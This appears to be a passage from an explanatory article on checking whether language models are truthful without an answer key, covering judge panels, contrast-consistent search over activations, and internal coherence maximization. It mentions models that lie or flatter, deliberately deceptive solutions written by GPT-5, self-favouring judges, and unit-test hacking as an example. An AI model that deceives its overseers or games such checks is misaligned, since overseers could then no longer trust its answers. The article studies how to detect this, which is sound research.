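The panel raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad mathematics problems, and from 36.7% to 56.7% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME score was the highest possible, because all 12 candidate solutions to each remaining problem were wrong. The AIME gain amounts to only six problems, but it also appeared when another model wrote the candidate solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be due to chance. A perfect selector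 would have reached 53.0%.

Repeated attempts by one model tend to reproduce the same error, whereas models from different families are more likely to make different ones. Wrong answers match much more often when a question has a few fixed options than on the AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Liu calls the share of questions on which every panel member gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. It was zero on the AIME, 3.0% on GPQA, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options.

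Liu also derives a formula for this floor. Let *p* be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, which varies with the question's difficulty, and let *s* be the chance that a wrong answer is the popular wrong one. For a panel of *M* models,

floor = *s*^*M* × E[(1 − *p*)^*M*],

where E is the average over questions. Suppose four models are each 70% accurate and 90% of their wrong answers are the popular one. If all questions are equally hard, so that errors are independent, the floor is 0.27⁴, or about 0.5%. If difficulty varies enough to give errors a correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 8%. These are unanimous verdicts, so nothing in the votes would distinguish them from correct ones.

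These results show that a varied panel can choose answers better than one model asked repeatedly, but not that an overseer can work out how often the panel is right. Liu predicted how often a panel's consensus would be correct, to within three percentage points on average, from the panel's accuracy, error correlation and pattern of wrong answers, but needed an answer key to measure those inputs. The consensus was right on 97% of grade-school mathematics problems and 37% of GPQA questions. Without a key, an overseer could use contradictions on complement pairs to prove that models share some errors, but this would give only a minimum for how many they share.

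### Ranking models without scoring them

An overseer who only has to choose between models may not need to know how truthful each one is. Suppose a judge approves a share *a*₁ of true answers and *a*₀ of false ones, whichever model wrote them. If θ is a model's truthfulness, the share of its answers that the judge approves is

*a*₀ + (*a*₁ − *a*₀)θ.

As long as *a*₁ is greater than *a*₀, a more truthful model gets a higher approval rate. Say the judge approves 60% of model X's answers and 50% of model Y's. If it approves 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, X's truthfulness is 62.5% and Y's is 50%. If it instead approves 70% of true answers and 20% of false ones, X's is 80% and Y's is 60%. The overseer can't tell which pair is right, but X is ahead in both. One judge is therefore enough to identify the ranking, but identifying each model's truthfulness requires further assumptions.

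*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and uses the term "strong constancy" for the requirement that the judge treats every model alike. It also proves a version for judges that may favor themselves, which requires at least two judges that treat all other models alike and at least four models to rank.

A judge's error rates can easily differ between models. Suppose 60% of X's answers are true and 50% of Y's, but Y's false answers are more persuasive. If the judge approves 90% of true answers from both models, 10% of X's false answers and 30% of Y's, it approves 58% of X's answers and 60% of Y's, and so rates the less accurate model higher. Errors that a model shares with the judge have the same effect, because a judge is more likely to approve a false answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers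 with a judge model's. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, and underrated models that were more accurate.

With three or more score levels, the ranking may not be identified even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average |
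|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, judge's scores | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Model Y, judge's scores | 36 | 20 | 44 | 2.08 |
| Model X, if the judge is sometimes too harsh | 5 | 75 | 20 | 2.15 |
| Model Y, if the judge is sometimes too harsh | 31 | 25 | 44 | 2.13 |

If the judge is always right, Y is better. But suppose it scores one in five answers that deserve a 2 as a 1, and makes no other mistakes. Then 15 of X's 1s and five of Y's should have been 2s, and X is better. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so scoring more answers wouldn't settle which model is better. Vossler and colleagues suggest checking whether a ranking changes under different assumptions about the judge. Some gaps between models are large enough that the ranking stays the same.

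## Searching a model's activations for truth without labels

An overseer with access to a model's internals can examine its activations as well as its answers. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads a text, and they determine what it writes next. A model that repeats a popular myth, or tells users what they want to hear, may still represent internally that the claim is false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find such a representation without labels, called **contrast-consistent search** (CCS). Like a consistency check, CCS relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true, but it searches the activations for a pattern that fits this rule rather than testing the model's answers.

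### How contrast-consistent search works

The method starts with a list of yes/no questions and has five steps:

1. Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts are a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token. This gives one vector φ for each text.
3. Normalize the vectors. The texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the first difference, subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.
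4. Train a probe that turns each normalized vector into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. The probe is σ(θ·φ + *b*), where training sets the weights θ and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes any number into that range.
5. Let *y* be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and *n* its output for the "No" text. Average *y* and 1 − *n*, and answer yes if the result is above 0.5.

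An ordinary probe learns its weights from labels. CCS instead chooses the weights that minimize the average over all questions of

loss = (*y* + *n* − 1)² + min(*y*, *n*)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence and is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. If *y* is 0.9 and *n* is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if both are 0.5. The averaged probability in the first case is 0.85, so the probe answers yes.

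A probe that gives high numbers to false texts can have as low a loss as one that gives them to true texts, so somebody also has to decide whether high numbers mean true or false. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations against the answer key and reported the better result. This hardly inflates the accuracy (coin flips scored this way would average about 52% on 400 questions), but it uses labels.

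They also suggested a way to tell which side is true without labels. If the probe puts two claims on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true should be false. The side where the probe puts this combined claim is then the false side. This could rule out the kind of mirror solution that three independent judges leave open, provided the model handles "and" correctly. But the test assumes that the two sides are truth and falsehood, and the beliefs of a consistent but mistaken person would also pass it.

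### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and commonsense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with the threshold set so that half the answers fell on each side, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%.

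In one experiment, CCS seemed to recover correct answers from a model that was giving wrong ones. The prompt began with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the absurd answers had little effect on most of the models, and a prefix with correct answers had similar effects to the absurd one. The prefix may therefore have confused UnifiedQA without making it imitate falsehoods, and none of the experiments involved a model that was lying.

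### Why any feature will do

Burns and colleagues argued that CCS should find truth because few other features of a model would be consistent in the same way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. (Sebastian Farquhar later led the work on semantic entropy.)

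Let *h* be any such feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Consider a probe with *y* = *h* and *n* = 1 − *h*. Its loss on each question is

(*h* + 1 − *h* − 1)² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0 + 0.

The second term is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. This loss can't be negative, so no probe has a lower one. The average of *y* and 1 − *n* is *h*, so the probe's answers match the feature.

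With two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", there are four possibilities:

| Feature | *y* and *n* for cats | *y* and *n* for the sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is yes | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| The question contains a digit | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| The question ends in a question mark | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| The question mentions a bridge | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

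These are also the four possible answer keys, so the loss rules out none of them. The same is true of the 2^100 keys for 100 questions. (Normalization does make the last two rows unreachable for a linear probe. It gives both groups of vectors an average of zero, so the probe's scores before squeezing have the same average in both groups and can't be high for every "Yes" and low for every "No".)

Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for real probes, whose outputs never quite reach 0 or 1. With a small correction to the loss, any probe can be turned into one that reports any chosen feature with the same loss. The new probe replaces *y* with 1 − *y* and *n* with 1 − *n* wherever the old probe's answer differs from the feature. This leaves the consistency term, (1 − *y* − *n*)², unchanged. The original confidence term rewards numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues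 correct it to use the smallest of *y*, *n*, 1 − *y* and 1 − *n*. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 then have a loss of 0.02, and so do the reversed outputs of 0.1 and 0.8. A probe's loss therefore can't be used to tell whether it has found truth.

The theorems don't show which probe training will produce, or even that a linear probe can express every feature. Requiring the probe to be linear may rule out little, however. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that activations can easily have more dimensions than there are training examples, in which case a linear probe can usually split the training questions almost any way. But an arbitrary split would be useless on new questions, and Burns and colleagues' probes did work on other datasets. Those trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so training had evidently found something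 general, at least on those datasets.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues suspected that training finds whichever feature is most prominent, roughly the one that accounts for the most variation in the activations. To test this, they added other features to the prompts and checked what the probes learned. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means. PCA finds the direction along which the differences between the two vectors in each contrast pair vary most, then splits the questions by which side of zero they fall on. K-means sorts the same differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points. The main results are for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

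In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. All three methods classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to chance (50%) when they were added. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

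This is a little odd, because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same added word. A probe that responded only to "Banana" would give both texts the same score and couldn't tell them apart. The probe must have responded to the combination of the added word and the proposed answer, for example by scoring "positive" high before "Banana" and low before "Shed". The first theorem describes this kind of probe.

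The second experiment tested the effect of opinions, which, unlike such words, do appear in real datasets. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly assigned verdict from her on each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. One could object that the prompt practically invites the model to adopt her view. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes might be tracking only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matches the one in the proposed answer, rather than her opinion.

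The third experiment avoids that second problem because Alice never gives a verdict on the text in question. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. The prompt began with examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered correctly except when the topic was a company, in which case she deliberately chose the wrong option. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes did well on the other 13 topics, so they hadn't just failed to learn the task. The probes differed only in their random starting points. An overseer without labels would see two groups of probes that disagree about companies and couldn't tell which group was right.

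The effects varied by method and model. PCA and k-means mostly classified the company texts correctly, and they could still identify topics when "Banana" and "Shed" were added. The distractions had less effect with T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. The researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes tracked it, and her dislike of companies had no clear effect. With T5-11B, a similar model, every unsupervised method did about as well as chance on topics once "Banana" and "Shed" were added. A probe trained on labels could still do the task, so the information was present but not prominent enough to find without labels.

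Ordinary changes to a prompt's wording also affect accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, more accurate on Chinchilla. An overseer could try several prompts, but would need labeled answers to know which one worked best.

### Why principal component analysis finds much the same thing

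If CCS worked because truth is consistent, a method that ignores consistency should do much worse. But in Burns and colleagues' own results, PCA, which ignores consistency, scored 70.1%, about one percentage point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

Schouten and Bloem worked out why by training probes on each part of the loss separately, using activations from Llama-2-7B. On Amazon reviews, the full method scored 93%, compared with 94% for the confidence term alone and 67% for the consistency term alone. To output numbers close to 0 or 1, a probe needs raw scores far from zero, which are easiest to get along directions where the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore pushes CCS toward the directions that PCA is designed to find.

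Consistency still has some use if it is measured relative to how much the activations vary. If they hardly vary along some direction, every score is close to zero, so every output is close to 0.5 and each pair trivially adds up to about 1. Schouten and Bloem instead look for directions along which the two vectors in a pair nearly cancel out even though the vectors vary a lot. Their method gives the same answer every time, whereas the accuracy of CCS on one dataset ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random start. It also ranks all the directions, so an overseer can see whether one stands out.

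On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top direction separated unpleasant options from pleasant ones, such as guests going hungry or being gracious after their host served dinner, and was about as good as guessing at picking the right option. The second direction was right 70% of the time. An overseer can see without labels that there are two strong directions, which is a useful warning that the pairs differ in more than truth. But it took labels to show that the second was the better guide to truth, and a single strong direction could still track something other than truth, such as "Banana".

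### Is truth the most prominent feature?

Defenders of the method can accept both theorems and still argue that truth may be the most prominent feature in practice. Contrast pairs are designed to make truth stand out, since the two texts in a pair share their topic and nearly all their wording. Burns and colleagues took the success of PCA as evidence that truth is prominent.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that a model might learn to represent truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so noticing one helps it predict what follows. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1% of the events mentioned definitely hadn't happened. Two mentions from the same article both referred to such events 0.09% of the time, twice as often as chance would predict.

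They then trained small models on sequences with two facts each, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. Either both facts were correct or both were random. If a fraction ρ of the sequences is correct and there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is reduces the model's prediction error on the second fact by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

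This is 1 bit if half the sequences are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer model learned to separate true from false along a line in its activations, though only long after it had memorized the facts. But "true" in this experiment means whatever the training data usually pair with a subject, so a common enough myth would count as true. The argument also explains only why a model would represent truth, not why truth would be more prominent than other features that help with prediction, such as who is speaking.

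Probes trained on labels provide some evidence that models have a general truth feature. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate there but 54.4% accurate on other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked earlier probes against a baseline given only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the baseline was 49% accurate, so they had learned more than wording. But in a 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another was 7% accurate on statements that one number is smaller, as if it had learned something like "the first number is bigger". In a 70-billion-parameter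 model, accuracy on the same test was 55%.

Negation causes similar reversals. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the main direction of the differences between their activations. He proves that this direction doesn't depend on which sentence in each pair is labeled true. Swapping the labels changes a difference *d* to −*d*, but the calculation uses products of *d* with itself, which stay the same. Labels are still needed to tell which end of the direction corresponds to true, and whoever writes the pairs must know that exactly one sentence in each is true.

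Without labels, a true sentence scored higher than a false one 93.8% of the time on 45 pairs of facts that a small Qwen model knew. This supports the view that truth is prominent in a model's activations. On a mixture of harder datasets, the rate fell to 63.8%, while a probe trained with labels reached 84.1%. When Vicidomini mixed ordinary pairs with negated ones, the main direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 is a perfect match) to a direction that separates true from false in ordinary sentences but gets negated ones backwards. Its similarity to the general truth direction, which works for both, was only 0.16.

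The relative strength of these two directions changes across a model's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes with labels at every layer of several models. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated sentences almost entirely backwards. At layer 7 of 32, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction explained about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated by the middle layers. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities on a list are in a given country, directions that separate true from false appeared in later layers and were less stable from layer to layer.

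Truth seems to be prominent when a capable model reads simple statements about facts it knows, provided the overseer looks at the right layer. But those are also the statements people can most easily check themselves. The evidence is weaker for harder questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately added competing features, and most unsupervised methods found the most prominent feature instead of the intended one.

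### What activations add

Activations give an overseer far more data than answers do, and they can reveal differences between models that give identical answers. But activations depend only on the model's weights and the text it reads, so they would be the same even if the correct answer to every question were reversed. Seeing them therefore doesn't rule out any answer key that was possible before, and the overseer still can't identify whether the model is truthful without assuming something about how truth appears in the activations.

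One such assumption is that only a few features behave like truth, and that one of them is truth. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and a search of its activations finds three candidates, each of which implies an answer key. The model's answers match these keys on 90, 70 and 40 questions. If one candidate is exactly right, the model's score is 90, 70 or 40. If the overseer also doesn't know which side of each candidate means "true", the score could be 10, 30 or 60 as well. This narrows the possible scores from 101 to 6, but they still range from 10 to 90.

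Burns has defended this assumption, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people, celebrities and others. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency rules wouldn't rule it out. Comparing probes from several models may not help either, since Gorbett and colleagues found that such probes make many of the same mistakes.

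Even the right feature wouldn't give an exact score, because probes are wrong on some questions. Suppose the overseer knows that the first candidate is truth, not just what the model believes, and that the probe is correct on at least 85 of the 100 questions. The model's answers matched the probe's on 90 questions, so the model's score is between 75 and 100.

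## Letting a model choose labels that cohere

Contrast-consistent search can settle on almost any yes/no feature because its loss requires little more than opposite answers to opposite claims. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed **internal coherence maximization** (ICM), which requires more and works with labels instead of activations. The model labels a set of claims itself, and a search looks for labels that don't contradict one another, with each label easy for the model to predict from the rest. The overseer then trains or prompts the model with these labels.

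### The score and the search

ICM gives every possible labeling a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

To calculate mutual predictability, the researchers hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the hidden label. They repeat this for every claim and add up the results. The second term counts pairs of labels that break a rule the researchers supplied, for example that two different answers to a math problem can't both be right. Without this term, a search could get a high score by labeling everything "true", because identical labels are very easy to predict. The weight α was usually between 20 and 50.

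A set of 1,000 claims has far too many labelings to score them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way to label the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks over time.
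5. Go back to step 2. The search can also revisit claims it has already labeled.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a poor start.

### Two opposite labelings

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second is that hacking unit tests (cheating on the checks for a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. A consistent labeling marks exactly one claim in each pair as true, so only four of the 16 possible labelings are consistent.

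Suppose the model gives these four labelings the invented probabilities below. The last column treats each pair as a single choice to keep the arithmetic short.

| Labeled as more harmless | Model's probability | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| Lying and hacking tests | 0.20 | −0.81 |
| Honesty and hacking tests | 0.10 | −3.04 |
| Lying and correct code | 0.10 | −3.04 |

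In the first row, when the model is given honesty as the more harmless option, it assigns correct code a probability of 0.6/0.7, or 86%. The probability is the same in the other direction, so the two logarithms sum to about −0.31.

The first two labelings are opposites. Neither contains a contradiction, and both are much more predictable than the mixed ones. The first wins only because the model initially gave it more probability. If we swapped the 0.60 and the 0.20, the second would win, even though nothing about honesty or code would have changed.

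Like activations, the score doesn't depend on the correct answers, so it can't rule out any answer key that obeys the rule. The model's prior, meaning the probabilities it learned in training, determines which labels win. To conclude that the winning labels are true, an overseer has to assume that this prior favors the truth.

Two experiments by Wen and colleagues show how strong the prior is. When they made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search corrected them. They also built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Labels that follow this rule are perfectly consistent, but ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has little to do with how a model judges poems.

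### How close the labels came

Wen and colleagues tested pretrained Llama models, which had learned only to predict text. The models judged solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions from TruthfulQA, picked the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows their accuracy on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels | Dataset's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
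|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | |

One person labeled each example in the Alpaca dataset, and the test key was a majority vote of four people, so "accuracy" there means agreement with human opinion. Human annotators were only 60% accurate on the blog posts, so that task is a small example of a model outperforming its overseers.

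They also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code.

These results are impressive, but the one on TruthfulQA wasn't fully label-free. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that the consistency rule for that dataset came from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if they were both true or both false, and opposite labels otherwise. Six answers can be labeled in 64 ways, but this rule allows only two, so a model that recognizes one answer as obviously false automatically gets the other five right.

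Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. In one, **bootstrapped labeling**, the model first labels some examples with no guidance. A random selection of those labels, half "true" and half "false", goes into a prompt for labeling a second batch, and labels from that batch go into a longer prompt for a third. Combined with a consistency rule, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. Even random labels, which contain no information about the answers, closed 53% to 93% of the gap, so much of it must have come from the model not understanding the task.

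The match with true labels also depended on having little data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, true labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. When they tried to reproduce it on Alpaca with the original code and settings, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and stopping at the peak would have required true labels to find it.

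Coherence does seem to matter, though. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, and ICM's worked better. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) ran a similar comparison on opinion surveys and found a gain of about eight points on two of them. Coherent labels probably make clear which concept the model should apply. If so, coherent labels based on the wrong concept should make that concept just as clear.

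### Self-improvement as coherence optimization

Why should a model become more accurate by agreeing with itself? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model gives them:

coherence = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

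In their account, debate between two copies of a model is an exact case of searching for coherent answers, and bootstrapping approximates that search. ICM uses a close variant that predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

In their example, a model gives a probability of 30% to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It divides the other 70% equally among four pairs, which combine mustard or some other sauce on burgers with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. If each food is considered separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 35%, so they beat mayonnaise. But that pair has a probability of only 17.5%, so the most coherent answer is mayonnaise on both.

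The example also shows that the most coherent labels aren't always the most accurate, even when the model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose those probabilities match what people really use, and we have to guess a random person's two sauces. Guessing mayonnaise for both gives the best chance of getting both right, at 30%. But each guess is then right only 30% of the time, whereas guessing mustard and ketchup would make each one right 35% of the time.

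The paper's main theorem is about a learner that has some true labels and some unlabeled questions. The learner looks for an answer key that fits the labels, with a penalty for keys that are improbable under some prior. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the learner's worst-case accuracy and show that the bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the data. (A sign error makes the printed bound too high, but the error is in a term that doesn't depend on the prior.) They then argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior anyone can get.

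That last step is an important assumption about the model. Accuracy in the theorem means agreement with answers drawn from the data-generating distribution. If that distribution is what people write, a popular myth counts as accurate. To conclude that accurate answers are true, we also have to assume that the model's training text favors true answers to the questions at hand.

One of the paper's bounds also depends on the number of labels. If the model gives the correct key a probability of 2^−50, the bound implies that 1,000 labeled examples guarantee an accuracy of at least 54% (with 95% confidence), and that 200 guarantee nothing. ICM uses no labeled examples of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already contains the equivalent of labels, so that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to fitting labels with a penalty, if the number of unlabeled questions is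 right. This would explain ICM, but it is a conjecture, supported by a heuristic argument that relies on two unproved approximations. They also acknowledge that a method with the best worst-case bound may not be the best in practice.

Qiu and colleagues say the search may end in a "coherent-but-false equilibrium" unless the correct key is more probable under the prior than a typical key drawn from it. But this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose four keys have probabilities of 45%, 35%, 10% and 10%, and the second is correct. It takes 1.5 bits to encode, compared with an average of 1.7, so it meets the condition, yet the first key, which is wrong, is still the most coherent. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a pretrained model contains enough information to single out one answer.

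Their experiments, which they call preliminary, had mixed results. A tiny judge model rated GPT-5's deliberately deceptive math solutions as more plausible than its honest ones when it read each solution alone, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to related problems fit together. In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 math problems, each in light of the others. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 46%, but identifying that round requires an answer key.

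In a third experiment, which the paper describes as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to 12 science questions and four emotional ones. After many rounds, it answered all of them in the same emotional style. For example, it described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". This similarity in style needn't make the answers more accurate.

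### Three harder tests

Most of these successes came from convenient datasets. Truth was the most prominent feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack one of these properties at a time:

| Challenge | Data | Llama 3.1 model |
|---|---|---|
| A feature more prominent than truth | Math solutions with an added feature, political statements, comments on news sites | 8B |
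| Imbalanced training data | Math solutions, 0% to 100% of them correct | 8B |
| Imbalanced training data | Sequences of computer commands, 50%, 99% or 100% of them safe | 8B and 70B |
| No determinate answer | Math solutions mixed with political value claims | 70B |

The researchers compared prompting with no examples, with random labels and with bootstrapped labels. They also tested several kinds of probe, including contrast-consistent search, PCA, and a probe trained on labels for the easy task of judging whether one number is larger than another. To show what was achievable, they included methods with access to true labels. They didn't run ICM itself, because bootstrapping had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute, and they didn't test fine-tuning.

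**Prominent features.** The model had to pick which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Following a professor is usually sensible, and the model had no way to detect that this one was right only half the time. A cue that is normally reliable could mislead a real overseer in the same way.

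The political statements, which didn't need an added feature, came from LIAR, a collection of fact-checked claims in which truth and political leaning are uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from almost every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

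**Imbalanced data.** An overseer looking for rare misbehavior will mostly have examples of good behavior. This should be a problem for contrast-consistent search, which subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". If every claim in the training data is correct, "Yes" is always the true answer, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did get much worse on math when all the training solutions were correct. But they did about as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were *incorrect*, even though the same argument applies.

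The command sequences were a more realistic test. Each was either ordinary system administration or an attempt to download and run malware. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75 with either model. Results were poor even with balanced data, partly because the methods picked up on features such as length.

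**Questions without an answer.** A good method should give math solutions clearly high or low scores, and give middling scores to claims about political values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the math solutions' share of the total variation in scores. The share would be close to 100% if the political claims all got middling scores, and 50% if both kinds of claim had the same spread. Some methods ranked math solutions well, but no method without true labels for the task reached 60%.

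Some of the probes had only learned to tell math from politics. More worryingly, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are easy to predict from one another, which is all that coherence requires. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei deliberately use ICM on moral questions because ground truth for them is so hard to construct. On such questions, coherent labels may reveal which values a model favors, but an overseer shouldn't take them as showing who is right.

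### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, hoping at least some would track truth. They took 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and weighted them either by agreement with the rest of the group or by accuracy on the easy number comparisons. Ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, but toxicity still dominated their results on the news comments.

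The second remedy was to use the easy labels directly, alone or with the loss from contrast-consistent search. The probe trained only on number comparisons was the best at spotting malicious commands after imbalanced training, because it never used the imbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. On LIAR, it followed political leaning like most of the others. Easy labels help only if whatever separates true from false on the easy task also separates them on the hard one, and here that depended on both the task and the model.

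No method did reliably well on all three challenges, not even the methods that combined both remedies. The researchers also made the tests easier by using the answer key to decide which end of each label-free probe meant "true". The models are from 2024. Stronger ones might represent truth more prominently, but also other things, such as what their users want to hear.

### Failures that leave no trace

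We know about these failures only because Canavan and colleagues had answer keys. An overseer using the same methods on LIAR without an answer key would see that the labels followed a clear pattern, but couldn't tell from the labels that the pattern was politics. As with contrast-consistent search, checking for contradictions wouldn't help. Running the search for longer might even make the labels more coherent.

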